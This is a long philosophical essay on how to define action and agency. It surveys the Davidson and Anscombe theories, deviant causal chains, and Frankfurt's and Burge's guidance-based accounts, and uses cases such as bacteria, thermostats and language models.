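# Defining action and agency: rival definitions, the case of the immune system, and what the disagreement does to reasoning about AI risk

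## What it would take to define action and agency

An action is something that a system does, as opposed to something that happens to it or in it. An agent is a system with the capacity to act, and agency is that capacity or its exercise. Philosophers have argued about these ideas since Plato and Aristotle, and biologists and computer scientists now apply them to things as different as bacteria, robots and trading programs. Most people agree about the clear cases but not about what those cases have in common.

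A wink and a blink can involve the same eyelid movement, but a wink is something a person does, while a blink usually just happens. Philosophers often illustrate this difference with arm movements. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts raising an arm to reach a book on a high shelf with having it rise because someone else lifts the wrist or a muscle spasms. An observer who saw only the path of the arm might be unable to tell these cases apart.

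Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that they raise it. On a common reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes as contested, some risings of arms are actions and others are not, and a definition of action has to identify the extra element that makes the difference. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume looked for it in a desire or act of will that caused the movement. Other philosophers doubt that there is an extra element, because the question assumes that an action is a movement plus something simpler.

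Action is hard to define partly because the grammar is ambiguous. In *Agents and their Actions*, Alvarez and Hyman (1998) point out that "a movement of the finger" can mean either someone's moving the finger or the finger's change of position. On their view, a person's action is her causing the change of position. When she raises her arm, the arm's rising is the result of her action, not the action itself, so no kind of event is an action when she reaches for a book but a mere happening when she has a spasm.

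### Broad and narrow senses

How demanding a definition of action has to be depends on what we want to distinguish actions from. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry points out that a fire is active when it burns a log, that ants building a nest act in a sense that the fire does not, and that a long tradition sets apart what people do intentionally, such as knitting a sweater or protesting an injustice. A criterion that separates the ants from the fire may still not pick out intentional action.

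In the broad sense, to act is to bring about a change in something, as acid acts on zinc or the wind acts on the branches of a tree. Agency of this sort is "virtually everywhere", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Agency* says that the Oxford English Dictionary traces "agent" in English to a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where it meant a force capable of acting on matter.

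Some philosophers think that talk of this kind is not literally true. Richard Taylor argued that acid is not an agent, because it makes no sense to say it is up to the acid whether it dissolves a lump of zinc. Alvarez and Hyman reply that the conclusion does not follow, because the acid has the power to dissolve zinc and exercises it, even though it cannot choose whether to do so. Taylor also held that inanimate things are always passive, but Alvarez and Hyman observe that nothing is active or passive in every respect. A boxer is the agent of the punches he lands and the patient, in the old sense of someone who undergoes something, of the punches he takes.

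In *Three Fallacies about Action*, Hyman also argues from the meaning of verbs that action doesn't always involve thought or intention. If it did, "grind" would need one meaning for a cook grinding meat and another for a bird's gizzard grinding seeds, but it means the same thing in both cases. People do assume that a man building a shed knows what he is doing, but that isn't part of what "build" means. They also assume that the Pope is wearing clothes when he walks across St Peter's Square, but "walk" means the same thing for the Pope as for a cat.

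These arguments make a good case that the broad sense is literal and coherent, but they do not by themselves settle whether the blink is something the person does. In a nervous tic, too, something makes the eyelid flutter, and on the broad account that something acts. The account still has to say whether what acts is the person or only a part of the person's body. Alvarez and Hyman admit that this boundary may be vague, and that they are unsure on which side of it a muscle contraction falls.

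In the narrow sense, only some things act. The most common version in philosophy limits agency to beings that can do things intentionally, typically for reasons. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that cognitive science needs a less demanding definition, since it has to describe a cat pouncing on a mouse and an infant reaching for a toy. Other versions include organisms as simple as bacteria. The serious disagreements are among these narrower definitions, because one broad enough to count acid as an agent does little to help someone decide whether a microbe or a machine is one.

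### What a definition has to do

A strict definition gives necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary if nothing counts as an action without meeting it, and sufficient if everything that meets it counts. *Defining Agency* (2009), by the cognitive scientists Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, considers the proposal that a system acts when it supplies the energy for what happens, and finds it inadequate. The proposal works for a cell, which acts when it pumps ions out through its membrane and does not act when water floods in and bursts it. But a gliding bird gets most of its push from the wind and steers with slight movements of its wings, and gliding towards a target seems to be something the bird does. Supplying the energy is therefore not necessary. It does not seem sufficient either, because a Parkinson's tremor runs on the body's own energy and few people would call it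 something the person does.

The bird and the tremor count against the proposal only because people already have a view about them. A definition that ignored such views would define something else, so it has to stay reasonably close to ordinary use. It also has to be more precise than ordinary use. Barandiaran and colleagues see a tension between these two requirements, because everyday concepts are imprecise but useful, while strict definitions easily end up too narrow or too broad. They present their own definition as a proposal that they may have to revise in light of later experiments and models.

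People usually want a definition because of cases about which nobody has a settled view. Agreement with common sense about winks is weak evidence that a definition is right about thermostats. Even a good definition may not give a clear answer in every case. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, hold that only mathematical concepts have sharp boundaries, and they expect their own definition of an autonomous agent to fail in borderline cases.

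### Circular definitions

A definition should also avoid relying on the idea it is supposed to explain, which artificial intelligence textbooks often fail to do. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of a textbook used that year by some 200 colleges and universities, define an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors. A later edition replaces "effectors" with "actuators" and gives examples, such as a robot's cameras and motors. But a sensor is a part with which a system perceives, and an effector is a part with which it acts, so someone who does not know whether a thermostat acts cannot find out by asking whether its switch is an effector.

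Franklin and Graesser show how much a definition of agency depends on the terms it leaves undefined. If the environment is whatever provides input and receives output, receiving input counts as sensing, and producing output counts as acting, then every computer program is an agent.

David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023) is more openly circular. Its first section, *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, defines an agent as "something that acts in an environment". Its examples include worms, thermostats, airplanes, companies and countries, and a later remark adds the wind and rain that erode a landscape. An earlier edition, in a section called *Agents*, listed gravity and a lamp. This engineering textbook therefore also uses the broad sense. To narrow it to the systems engineers build, the earlier edition distinguishes "purposive"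 agents, which prefer some states of the world to others. It treats whether a dog is purposive as a modelling assumption that may suit one application and not another.

Franklin and Graesser's own definition of an autonomous agent is only partly circular. Their agent is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on over time. It acts to further its own agenda, and its present actions affect what it senses later. Franklin and Graesser leave "senses", "acts" and "agenda" undefined, but their definition still excludes some things. A payroll program fails because its output does not normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then lies dormant until someone calls it again. Anyone can check both facts without first deciding whether the program acts. Thermostats and bacteria qualify, which Franklin and Graesser accept as one of the risks of having a definition at all.

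Circularity is not always a fault, either. Hyman defines an action as the causing of some kind of change, and does not claim that causation and change are simpler ideas than action. The definition is "connective rather than reductive", a distinction that draws on the philosopher P. F. Strawson. It shows how several equally abstract ideas fit together, without building one out of the others. That works well when people can already apply the related ideas, as anyone can apply causation and change on seeing that the sun has melted the butter. "Agenda" and "effector" help much less, because people who disagree about whether a thermostat acts will also disagree about how to apply those words.

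### Starting from the action or from the agent

An action needs an agent, and an agent is something that acts, so most writers define the two together. Barandiaran and colleagues treat understanding action and understanding agency as parallel tasks, and warn against presupposing either one to define the other. In practice an account has to start somewhere, and the problems it faces depend on where it starts.

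An account that begins with action has to say what makes an event an action. It can then define an agent as any being capable of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as standard a version in which intentional action is fundamental and other actions derive from it. If someone turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar counts as an action only because turning on the light was intentional. This holds whether the two are separate actions or one action under two descriptions. Such an account can leave open where the agent begins and ends. This matters little for people, whose boundaries nobody disputes, but it is a gap when the candidate is a swarm or a network of computers.

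An account that begins with the agent must first define the agent's boundary. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) works with simple mathematical universes and counts a pattern spread over space and time as an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. Biehl notes that soap bubbles also have this property, so being an entity is not enough to make something an agent. The thesis then defines what it is for an entity to act and to perceive, but leaves the pursuit of goals undefined.

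Beginning with the agent also requires a rule for separating what the agent does from what happens to it, since people are agents and still have tics. A traditional rule holds that actions are the events an agent causes. Alvarez and Hyman argue that this leads to a regress. Suppose a woman's raising her arm is an event she causes. If her causing it is also an action, then by the same rule she caused that as well, and caused the causing of it, and so on without end. If it is not, the rule needs some principle for deciding which causings are actions, and Alvarez and Hyman find none that works. They avoid the regress by identifying the action with the causing itself, so that there is no further event for her to have caused.

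For Hyman, "agent" names a role that something has in relation to a particular action, much as "buyer" names a role in a sale, whereas computer scientists mostly use the word for a kind of system. People who ask whether a language model is an agent are normally asking whether it is that kind of system, so pointing to one change the model brought about will not answer them. Even in this second sense, whether something is an agent may depend on its surroundings. Franklin and Graesser hold that a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in an environment without light.

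### Three questions that get mixed up

Disputes about these definitions often conflate three questions: what the word means, whether it marks a real division in nature, and which notion would serve a particular purpose. Each question requires a different kind of evidence.

The evidence for what the word means is how people use it. Hyman's remarks about "grind" and the dictionary's alchemist are evidence of this kind, but neither can show that wasps and builders share anything a biologist should care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relies on the same distinction when it defends the theory that explains intentional actions by the mental states that cause them. That theory might be wrong about what "agency" means and still be a good account, open to correction by experiment, of one central kind of agency.

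Jon Bowen, a philosopher writing in the essay collection *AI & Agency* by Newman, Birhane and colleagues (2019), argues that the division exists in nature, in how things behave. A dropped object stops when it hits the ground, whereas a person who wants to go further down can fetch a shovel, then a jackhammer. Bowen considers this way of adapting to obstacles a real pattern that animals have evolved to perceive, and even infants seem to distinguish animate from inanimate motion in displays made of points of light. The evidence from infants is weaker than the shovel example, because people also tend to explain the movements of animated shapes by desires and beliefs, as Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found in 1944, and the shapes have neither.

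A notion of agency can suit one purpose and fail another. Osonde Osoba, an information scientist writing in the same collection, wants a concept for assigning responsibility. He defines an agent as an entity that can cause change in its world in pursuit of private goals, and describes agency in this sense as close to a useful fiction. Russell and Norvig want a tool for analysing systems. The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* grants that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when someone enters "2 + 2 =", but remarks that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. The calculator is therefore not a counterexample to their definition, though it would be a problem for anyone who used the same words to describe a real division in nature. A court and a robotics laboratory could adopt different notions without either being mistaken.

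Five awkward cases show how the rival definitions differ. A bacterium swims towards food and away from poisons without a nervous system. A thermostat turns a heater on when a room gets too cold and off when it is warm enough. An immune system, whose cells are spread throughout the body, detects invading microbes, attacks them, and often responds faster the next time they appear. A company signs contracts, owns property and outlives its founders, though every signature comes from a person or from a machine that a person set up. A language model calculates which piece of text is likely to come next, and other software may turn that text into a web search, a payment or a running program.

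## Action as behaviour done for a reason

Most philosophers, including those who reject it, now start from a definition of action based on the things people do on purpose. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (first published in 1957), and Donald Davidson, in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001, with papers going back to 1963), both hold that an event is an action if it is intentional under some description, and both tie acting intentionally to acting for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these two claims the standard conception of action. Anscombe and Davidson explain acting for a reason differently, and the standard theory combines the standard conception with Davidson's account, in which the reason causes the behaviour.

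### Intentional under some description

One event can fit many descriptions, and the person involved may know only some of them. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* illustrates this with her example of a man sawing a plank. He may not know that the plank belongs to Smith, but sawing Smith's plank and sawing the plank in front of him are the same action. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who in a single action struck a man intentionally and struck his own father unintentionally.

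In an example of Davidson's, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a burglar. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man's reason, that he wanted to turn on the light, explains the action when it is described as flipping the switch but not when it is described as alerting the burglar. Alerting the burglar is still something he did, because the same event was intentional under another description.

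Davidson tests the idea on three ways a man might spill his coffee. He might spill it on purpose. He might empty his cup on purpose, thinking it holds tea, in which case he spills the coffee unintentionally, but spilling it is still his action. Or someone might jiggle his hand. "He spilled the coffee" is true in all three cases, but in the third the spilling is not his action, because nothing he was doing intentionally was also the spilling.

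Davidson counts mistakes as actions too. Strictly speaking, nobody can misread a sign on purpose, but misreading is a way of reading, and people read on purpose. Similarly, a naval officer who sinks the *Bismarck* thinking it is the *Tirpitz* is the agent of the sinking. So is an officer who sinks it by pressing the firing button in the belief that this will summon a steward with tea. If a wave throws him against the button, the ship still sinks, but Davidson does not count him as the agent.

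These cases explain why no list of verbs can separate actions from mere happenings. "He blinked", "he coughed" and "he rolled out of bed" could each describe either one. An event can be intentional under one description and not under another, but it is an action, however we describe it, if it is intentional under at least one description.

The rule also extends an agent's responsibility from small movements to their effects. A queen moves her hand, empties a vial into the king's ear and kills him. Davidson argues that once she has moved her hand there is nothing left for her to do, so the killing must be the movement itself, described by its effect. He concludes: "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates an awkward consequence of this view with a man who poisons a household by pumping contaminated water. It seems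 true that he moved his hands before he poisoned anyone, but if the two are the same event, he moved his hands before he moved his hands. Alvin Goldman and others avoid this result by counting several actions, with the intentional one generating the rest, and the definition is compatible with both views, as it was in the burglar case.

The definition is not yet an account of action, because it doesn't explain what makes behaviour intentional. Davidson concedes that he has so far explained something obscure in terms of something more obscure.

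### Desire, belief and cause

Suppose a cook adds sage to a stew to improve the taste. Davidson explains her action by two of her mental states. The first is a "pro attitude", his term for any attitude in favour of actions of a certain kind, including lasting values, a sense of duty and passing whims. Here, it is her desire to improve the taste. The second is her belief that what she is doing is an action of that kind, in this case that adding sage will improve the taste. Davidson calls the pair her primary reason.

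The pair rationalises what she does, meaning that it shows what counted in favour of the action from her point of view. The reason need not be a good one. A man might have a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint, and give in to it one day without ever thinking it worth doing. The pair also rationalises the action only under some descriptions. If the sage makes a guest ill, the cook's reason does not explain why she made the guest ill.

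A person can have such a reason and still not act on it. The cook might want a tastier stew and believe that sage would help, but put in the sage only because she mistook it for parsley or because someone knocked her arm. So Davidson adds that the desire and the belief must cause the action.

Davidson's main argument for this addition concerns people who have more than one reason to act. Suppose a man who poisons Charles wants both to spare him further pain and to get him out of the way. Either desire would make sense of the poisoning. There still seems to be a fact about which one moved the man, though he may be wrong about it himself. Davidson argues that what makes one of them the reason he acted is that it caused the action, and that philosophers who deny this must give some other account of the word "because". This demand is now known as Davidson's Challenge.

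When Davidson published the argument in 1963, many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes. A. I. Melden argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, whereas a driver's intention to signal a turn is part of what makes raising his arm a signal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, yet the sun's rays and the burn are still separate things. Other critics held that causes work by general laws, and that no strict law links desires to behaviour. Davidson agreed that there is no such law, but denied that one was needed. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, there need not be a law linking events reported on those pages. He held that some law must cover the two events under some description, and for reasons and actions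 that description may be neurological or physical.

These replies show that reasons can be causes, but they do not explain how a reason has to cause a movement for the movement to be intentional.

### Intention as a separate state

In his 1963 paper, Davidson thought he could explain action without treating intentions as separate states. Saying that James went to church with the intention of pleasing his mother only redescribed his going in terms of his reasons. Davidson later gave up this view, pointing out that someone may intend to build a squirrel house without having deliberated about it or done anything towards it. There is then no action to redescribe, so the intention must be a state of the person. It would be strange if that state disappeared when the work began. Someone who has written only the first letter of "action" still seems to intend to write the rest, just as she did a moment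 earlier.

Davidson took this state to be a judgment that the action is desirable, without the qualification "all things being equal". Michael Bratman objected in 1987 that intentions settle what a person will do in a way that such judgments do not. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who can take one holiday a year finds Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally attractive. Once she intends to go to Daytona Beach, she can stop deliberating and book a hotel, though she still thinks Poughkeepsie just as good. Desires do not settle what a person will do either. A man may want clean teeth and believe that he needs a dentist to get them, yet stay at home until he forms the intention to go.

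Most defenders of the theory now follow Bratman in treating intention as a state that does not reduce to desire and belief. In the usual version, a desire and a belief cause an intention, which causes the movement. This extra step makes the theory more realistic about planning, but it also adds another point where the causal chain can go wrong.

### Deviant causal chains

In an example from Davidson, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could be rid of both by loosening his hold. The desire and the belief so unnerve him that his hands loosen. They rationalise loosening his hold, and they cause it to loosen, but he does not let go intentionally, and the loosening is not an action at all.

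Bratman's addition rules out the case as Davidson tells it, because this climber never decides to let go. But suppose he does form the intention to let go, and is so horrified at having formed it that his grip fails before he begins to carry it out. His intention to loosen his hold has then caused his hold to loosen, but he still hasn't let go on purpose.

In the case of the nephew, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Roderick Chisholm, the causal chain goes wrong later. A man intends to kill his uncle and inherit a fortune. On the way to his uncle's house he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. His intention led him to make the drive, and the drive led to the death he wanted, but he did not kill his uncle intentionally. Davidson discusses a similar case of Daniel Bennett's, in which a gunman misses his victim by a mile but his shot stampedes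 wild pigs, which trample the victim to death.

Philosophers call the nephew's case consequential deviance and the climber's basic deviance. The nephew does act, because he drives and steers intentionally, and so he kills his uncle in the sense in which the man at the light switch alerts the burglar. The theory is wrong only about whether the killing was intentional. In the climber's case, it is wrong about whether there was an action at all, which is what it was meant to determine.

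Defenders say that the mental states must cause the movement "in the right way", and they have tried to repair the definition by specifying what that way is.

**Immediate causation.** Alfred Mele requires the intention to be the proximate cause of what the person does, with nothing in between. This handles the revised climber case, because an attack of nerves comes between the climber's intention and the slipping of his hands. It does not help with the nephew case, because a death is never the immediate effect of an intention, even in a murder that goes to plan. Also, when someone lets go of a rope on purpose, nerve signals and muscle contractions come between the intention and the opening of the hand. Mele needs a criterion other than immediacy to count these as part of the action and the attack of nerves as an interruption.

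**Sensitivity.** Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith require the movement to vary with the content of the intention and with information about what is needed to carry it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to the climber. If he were letting go on purpose, he would open his hands differently on a stickier rope, and he would do something else if he noticed that a safety latch held the rope to his hips. When nerves loosen his grip, his hands slip in the same way whatever the circumstances. The sensitivity condition explains more than immediacy does because it identifies something wrong with the attack of nerves as a cause.

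Sensitivity can also extend to consequences. A competent gunman would have aimed elsewhere if his victim had been standing elsewhere, whereas the nephew would not have followed the pedestrian down a different street. But a familiar kind of counterexample remains, in which a neurologist reads a paralysed patient's intentions from a scanner and, as a favour, stimulates the patient's nerves to produce exactly the arm movements intended. It is doubtful that the patient, rather than the neurologist, is moving the arm. A defender can exclude causal chains that pass through another person's choices. That gives the verdict many people want, but the exclusion looks as if it was added only to reach that verdict.

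**Sustained control.** Harry Frankfurt argued that the causes of a movement matter less than whether the person guides it while it is happening. His view applies to much more than repairing Davidson's. Kieran Setiya builds guidance into a causal account, which requires that the desire to do something cause the behaviour and continue to guide it towards its object. Once the climber's fingers start to slip, his desires and intentions no longer influence them, so the case fails the test. The nephew guides his car for most of the journey but has no control over who steps into the road. Flicking a switch is over almost at once, so guidance in such a short action can only mean being ready to correct the movement.

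Mele and Paul Moser propose a more direct repair for the cases of the nephew and the pigs, requiring that events follow the agent's plan. The nephew's plan did not include a road accident, and the gunman's did not include pigs. The requirement does not help with the climber, because if he had a plan, it was that his grip would loosen and the other man would fall, and that is what happened. The requirement must also allow some deviation from the plan, because a gunman who aims at the heart and hits the neck has still killed intentionally. In an early proposal of this kind, David Armstrong asked only that events follow the agent's practical reasoning "at least roughly", in Davidson's paraphrase.

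A workable theory therefore needs at least two conditions, one for the movement and another for its consequences. Philosophers can state both without using the word "action", so the theory is not openly circular. But they still have to decide how much sensitivity is enough, how closely events must match the plan, and which intervening causes count as interruptions. People tend to settle these points by asking whether the person acted intentionally, which is what the conditions were supposed to determine. The theory also becomes circular if "guidance" means that the agent is in control. Defining guidance as an intention controlling the muscles through some feedback mechanism avoids this problem, but requires an account of the mechanism.

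Several philosophers have turned to cognitive science to describe the right kind of causation. Wayne Wu traces deviance to a lack of attention, Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie to failures in the fine-grained intentions that control particular movements, and Joshua Shepherd to failures in the causal pathways responsible for flexible behaviour. Goldman had suggested in 1970 that providing this description was a job for science. Davidson had once expected to define "the right way" without circularity, but came to "despair of spelling out" how attitudes must cause an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed solution.

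This gap does limited harm when the theory is applied to human beings, because people already know what to think about the climber and the theory helps to organise that knowledge. It does more harm with an unfamiliar system, because people have no existing judgement about it and the phrase "in the right way" gives them little help in forming one.

### Accounts that do without mental causes

Anscombe describes intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the person's reason, rather than defining them by their causes. Her central example in *Intention* is a man who pumps poisoned water into a house's supply by moving his arm. Asked why he is moving his arm, he can answer that he is pumping. Asked why he is pumping, he can answer that he is poisoning the people inside. Each answer gives a wider description of the same action, and together they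 show how he is doing one thing to achieve another. If he replied that he hadn't known he was pumping, he would not be pumping intentionally.

An agent therefore has to know what he is doing, and on Anscombe's view he knows it without observing himself. She calls this practical knowledge and, borrowing a phrase from Aquinas, "the cause of what it understands". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means at least that the knowledge makes the action the kind of action it is, much as a design makes a pile of materials a house. If what the man does fails to match his idea of what he is doing, the mistake is in the action. Anscombe also links intention to belief, so he cannot be pumping in order to poison the household if he accepts that pumping will not poison it.

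This account gives the right result for the climber. If asked why he is letting go, he would say that he isn't, and that his grip has failed. The account has more trouble with Davidson's example of a man who presses hard on a page to make ten carbon copies. The man doubts that the tenth sheet is legible, so he does not know that he is making ten copies. If it is legible, he has still made ten copies intentionally.

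Anscombe's successors also have to meet Davidson's Challenge. One answer explains actions by their goals and treats such explanations as basic. If Mary would have eaten the asparagus even if it had not been delicious, but would not have eaten it if it had been unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. A causal theorist can accept that this is a good test and say that it works because her concern for her health caused her to eat. The goal theorist denies that the test needs a causal explanation. Neither side has a decisive argument, and Sarah Paul has argued that non-causal accounts face problems that parallel deviance.

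Other critics object that the standard theory reduces a person to a place where desires cause muscles to move. Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Actions*, says that the theory "leaves agents out", and supports the charge with things people do by not moving. One person decides not to take a chocolate and keeps her arm still, and another lets the telephone ring. Both do something intentionally, for a reason, but what they do is not a bodily movement. Whether people act by moving or by not moving also matters little when we explain their behaviour. A woman who wants revenge on a producer might spoil the show by drugging the lead performer's drink or by staying at home, and her wish for revenge explains either equally well.

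Randolph Clarke replies that an intention not to act can explain why an event fails to happen, much as an intention to act explains why one happens. Carolina Sartorio doubts that this covers every case, since a person may fail to help a friend move house because she never formed the intention to help, rather than because she formed an intention not to. Hornsby's examples show that defining action as a kind of bodily movement leaves out part of what people do for reasons, but they do not show that the agent is missing from the cases where people move. Mele answers that broader charge by saying that the agent is the human being who acts, and that no part of the mind has to stand in for her.

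Agent-causal theorists such as Chisholm and Timothy O'Connor hold that the person causes the movement, and that this causing does not reduce to causing by events or states inside her. This would explain why the climber's slip is not an action, since his nerves caused it and he did not. Davidson replies with a dilemma. If the agent's causing of the movement is a further event, it is either another action, which also needs explaining, or a causing that is not something she does, which is harder to understand than action was. If it is not a further event, then saying that she caused her action only says that she did it. C. D. Broad had objected in 1952 that a person lasts for decades, so naming her as the cause does not explain why her arm went up at noon rather than at some other time.

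Volitionists, among them Carl Ginet and Hugh McCann, trace action to acts of will that nothing causes. Gilbert Ryle objected that if an act of will makes a movement an action, a further act of will must make the first one an action, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this objection unfair, because volitionists hold that acts of will are actions by their own nature. But that answer takes for granted that acts of will are actions, which is what most needed explaining. Uncaused acts of will are also hard to fit into a brain in which events have causes. Nor do volitions remove the problem of deviance, because volitionists too require the act of will to cause the movement in the right way, and a climber's act of will could unnerve him as easily as his intention could.

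### Animals and infants

On the standard conception, every action depends on an intentional one, and on the standard theory, intentional action depends on beliefs and desires. A creature without beliefs would therefore never act. Davidson accepted something close to this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief, and that animals lack it. A cat stalking a bird, or an infant who cannot yet speak, would then be no more an agent than the man whose hand someone jiggles.

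Few philosophers now accept that conclusion. Some defend the theory by attributing more mental capacities to animals. Angelica Kaufmann argues that chimpanzees plan in a way that satisfies Bratman's account, and Daniel Dennett holds that it is legitimate to attribute beliefs wherever doing so helps to predict behaviour. But Kim Sterelny points out that drives, which need not represent anything, can sometimes explain behaviour as well as desires do. Others lower the requirements for agency. Helen Steward cites research suggesting that people learn to see things as agents before they learn to attribute beliefs to them, which would be surprising if the idea of an agent were the idea of something that acts on beliefs. Another argument is that if infants had no agency of any kind, it would be hard to explain how they develop the adult kind.

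Some critics extend the complaint to adults, who drive to work or improvise jazz without consulting beliefs and desires. Defenders of the theory have a good reply, because it does not require conscious reasoning. Davidson asks only that the agent could have reasoned her way to the action if she had been aware of her attitudes and had the time. A driver's small adjustments also serve an intention to get somewhere. Defenders cannot give the same reply for an organism that has no such intentions.

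Defenders therefore usually fall back on the modest reading of the theory, as an account of one central kind of agency. On this reading the cat is not a counterexample, because the theory does not cover it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this reading compatible with simpler kinds of agency, including the minimal agency that some researchers ascribe to bacteria. One of its entries distinguishes several levels: involuntary behaviour, purposeful activity, intentional action, and the autonomous action of self-conscious agents.

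The reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claim that Anscombe and Davidson share. If a cat can act without acting intentionally, then something can be an action without being intentional under any description. Their claim then applies only to creatures that act for reasons, and what the cat, the infant and the cook have in common needs a different explanation.

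## Action as movement guided by the whole animal

Harry Frankfurt's *The Problem of Action* (1978) proposes that a cat, an infant and a cook might all act in the same sense, because each guides its own movements while they are happening. Davidson had tried to identify actions by what comes before a movement. Frankfurt thought this made the difference between acting and being moved depend on the movement's history, as if a person could tell that she was raising her arm only by knowing what had caused it to rise. In his view, the two differ in themselves, and a movement is an action if the person is guiding it as it occurs.

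### Readiness to correct

A person can guide a movement without effort. In Frankfurt's best-known example, a driver lets his car coast downhill. Gravity moves the car, and the driver never intervenes because he is satisfied with its speed and direction. He is still guiding the car, because he is prepared to intervene and could do so more or less effectively. He would not be guiding it if he were asleep, and so not prepared to intervene, or if his brakes and steering had failed, and so unable to, even if the car followed the same path.

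Frankfurt applies the idea to bodies by defining behaviour as purposive when it is open to adjustments that make up for interference, and when whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustments. The second condition seems to exclude a weight on a spring. Pulling the weight down stretches the spring, which then draws the weight back up, so the pull explains both the disturbance and the return. When a gust pushes a walker sideways, the gust explains her stagger, but only a separate mechanism in her body explains why she leans back into the wind. Her walking is purposive even on a calm day, when that mechanism may have nothing to correct, because it would correct a stagger if one occurred.

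Frankfurt's view allows that actions have causes. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, wants to replace the causal theory with guidance, but he too accepts that causal mechanisms make guidance possible. He rejects the idea that the causes must be mental states whose content matches the action. He thinks people are reluctant to count deviant causal chains as action because the person in them has lost control. He admits that this alone does not refute the causal theory, since its defenders might explain the same reluctance in their own terms.

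Alfred Mele has argued that control depends on mental causes. It is natural to say that the driver is prepared to brake because he wants to reach the bottom of the hill safely. Di Nucci disagrees and suggests treating readiness as a disposition, which a thing can have without ever exercising it, just as a glass can be fragile and never break. Mele's description suits the driver better, but it is less helpful for creatures that may not want anything.

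### The pupil and the spider

A person's pupils widen when the light fades. This fits the definition of purposive behaviour, because the eye keeps adjusting the opening to the light, but the person is not widening her pupils. Frankfurt concludes that the agent guides some purposive movements, while a mechanism that we cannot identify with the agent produces others. Only the movements that the agent guides are actions. This restriction keeps many of the body's automatic adjustments from counting as things the person does, but it makes the theory depend on a distinction between the person and the mechanism in her eye.

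Frankfurt finds the same distinction in spiders. A spider walking along the ground moves its own legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the legs move but the spider is not moving them. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, a set of lecture slides, reconstructs the reasoning as follows. The lives of spiders contain the same contrast between actions and mere happenings as the lives of people. Spiders do not deliberate or have intentions, so intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders. Since the contrast is the same in people, intention cannot explain it there either.

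Another lecture, *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, asks whether we can be sure that spiders lack intentions, and refers students to research on spider cognition by Robert Jackson and Fiona Cross. Some jumping spiders reach their prey by a detour during which they lose sight of it, which looks much like planning. Frankfurt could use a simpler animal instead, but the simpler the animal, the less obvious it is that it shares what a person has when she raises her arm. A defender of the standard theory can also reply that the contrast in the spider's case merely resembles the one in ours. Frankfurt's argument is a good reason to look for an account that covers both spiders and people, but it does not prove that human action is independent of intention.

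### What an organism does and what its parts do

Tyler Burge, in *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009), extends action to single cells. He counts swimming, eating, mating and navigating as active behaviour, whether in a person, a fish or a paramecium, a single-celled organism that swims by beating tiny hairs. He describes these as "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism" (quoted in Pollon, *Agency in the Natural World*, 2019) that comes from the individual's central capacities for behaviour and not purely from its subsystems. Burge says this is a guide to the examples, not a definition.

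When a paramecium eats, it turns its body so that the opening of its gullet faces the food. Only part of the animal widens the gullet, but eating involves the whole organism. Digestion and the passage of proteins through the membrane do not involve the whole organism in this way; parts of it carry them out. By the same standard, an immune response looks like something that a part of the animal does.

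Burge does not count everything the whole animal does as an action. He attributes shivering, coughing, sneezing and a deer's freezing in the headlights to the animal, but classes them as passive because the animal's central capacities do not normally coordinate them. Coughing is active, however, when a person does it to attract attention. Burge does not require flexibility for agency, and he allows that at the simplest levels it may be "just reaction". The philosopher Fermín Fulda takes a similar view of bacteria, which he considers too adaptive to be mere machines, though they lack a thinker's open-ended responsiveness to rational norms. He describes agency as a capacity of the organism's overall behaviour to respond to what its surroundings allow it to do.

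Burge's account relies heavily on the phrase "central behavioral capacities", and Pollon argues that nothing in biology corresponds to it. For larger animals, Burge points roughly to the central nervous system, but that also controls shivering, coughing, sneezing and breathing, which he does not want to count as actions. Narrowing the centre to the brain's two hemispheres gives a better list of actions. However, perception and planning take place there, so action would then require mental representation. Burge set out to avoid that requirement, under which a paramecium could not act.

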